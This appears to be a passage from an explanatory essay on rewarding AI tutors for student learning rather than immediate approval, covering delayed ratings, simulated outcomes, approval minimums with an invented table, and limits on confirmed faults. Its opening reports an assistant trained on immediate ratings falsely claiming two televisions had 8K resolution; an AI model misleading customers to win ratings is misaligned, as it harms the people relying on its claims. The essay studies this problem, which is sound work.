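People gave the two assistants nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its customers much worse off. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

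A tutor could do something similar by showing the student how she did on a new problem before asking whether last week's comment had helped. But judging a comment is harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution, because the student can't see how she would have done after a different comment. She might blame a good hint for her failure on a hard problem. The developer would need the test result anyway, and could use it directly as the reward. The late rating would add the student's opinion of whether the effort was worthwhile.

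Simulating the outcome would avoid the wait, but Liang and colleagues' argument for simulation is weaker for teaching. They point out that the assistant can't exploit mistakes in the simulated outcomes, because what it tells the customer doesn't change the product. A tutor's words are supposed to change what the student can do, so the simulation has to respond to them, which brings back the problem of unrealistic simulated students. Their tests included advice about which online course to take, but not teaching.

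### Approval as a minimum

A developer could also require a minimum level of approval and ignore any approval above it. Training would then maximise learning among the replies that meet the minimum. The table applies this rule to the invented scores for the four messages.

| Minimum approval | Messages that qualify | Best of these a week later | Chance of solving a new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
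| 0.5 | A (praise), C (solution), D (hint) | D | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | A, C | C | 0.4 |
| 0.85 | A | A | 0.2 |

With a minimum of 0.5, the rule excludes the bare "Wrong" in message B, which has an approval of 0.2, and selects the hint. Unlike in a weighted sum, approval above the minimum does not add to a message's score, so the praise gets no advantage from its approval of 0.9. But if the developer raises the minimum slightly, to 0.7, the hint no longer qualifies and the tutor gives away the solution, which can reduce learning by a third.

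Researchers already have methods for training with minimums. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that maximises one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. *L3Ms* (2024) sets minimums so that developers don't have to search for suitable weights, but the minimums apply to the average across replies rather than to each reply. The tutor could therefore reach an average approval of 0.7 by sending the hint half the time and the solution the other half, which would give students a 50% chance of success a week later. This is better than always sending the solution, but the average can also meet the minimum while a group of students dislikes nearly everything they receive.

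The minimum level of approval is hard to choose. Ideally it would be the level below which people stop reading or leave, but nobody seems to know where that is. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes future work to measure how much friction students tolerate before they abandon a tutor. The level probably also varies with the task. If students give lower ratings when a problem is hard, a fixed minimum would push the tutor to give away solutions to the hardest problems. It would be better to compare each rating with the usual rating for the same problem.

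A limit on confirmed faults would avoid some of these difficulties. The developer would check complaints against the conversation and count only those that were accurate, such as complaints that the tutor was rude, misread the work or marked a correct answer wrong. Message D would pass no matter how many students found it annoying, because asking what the 3 multiplies is not a fault.
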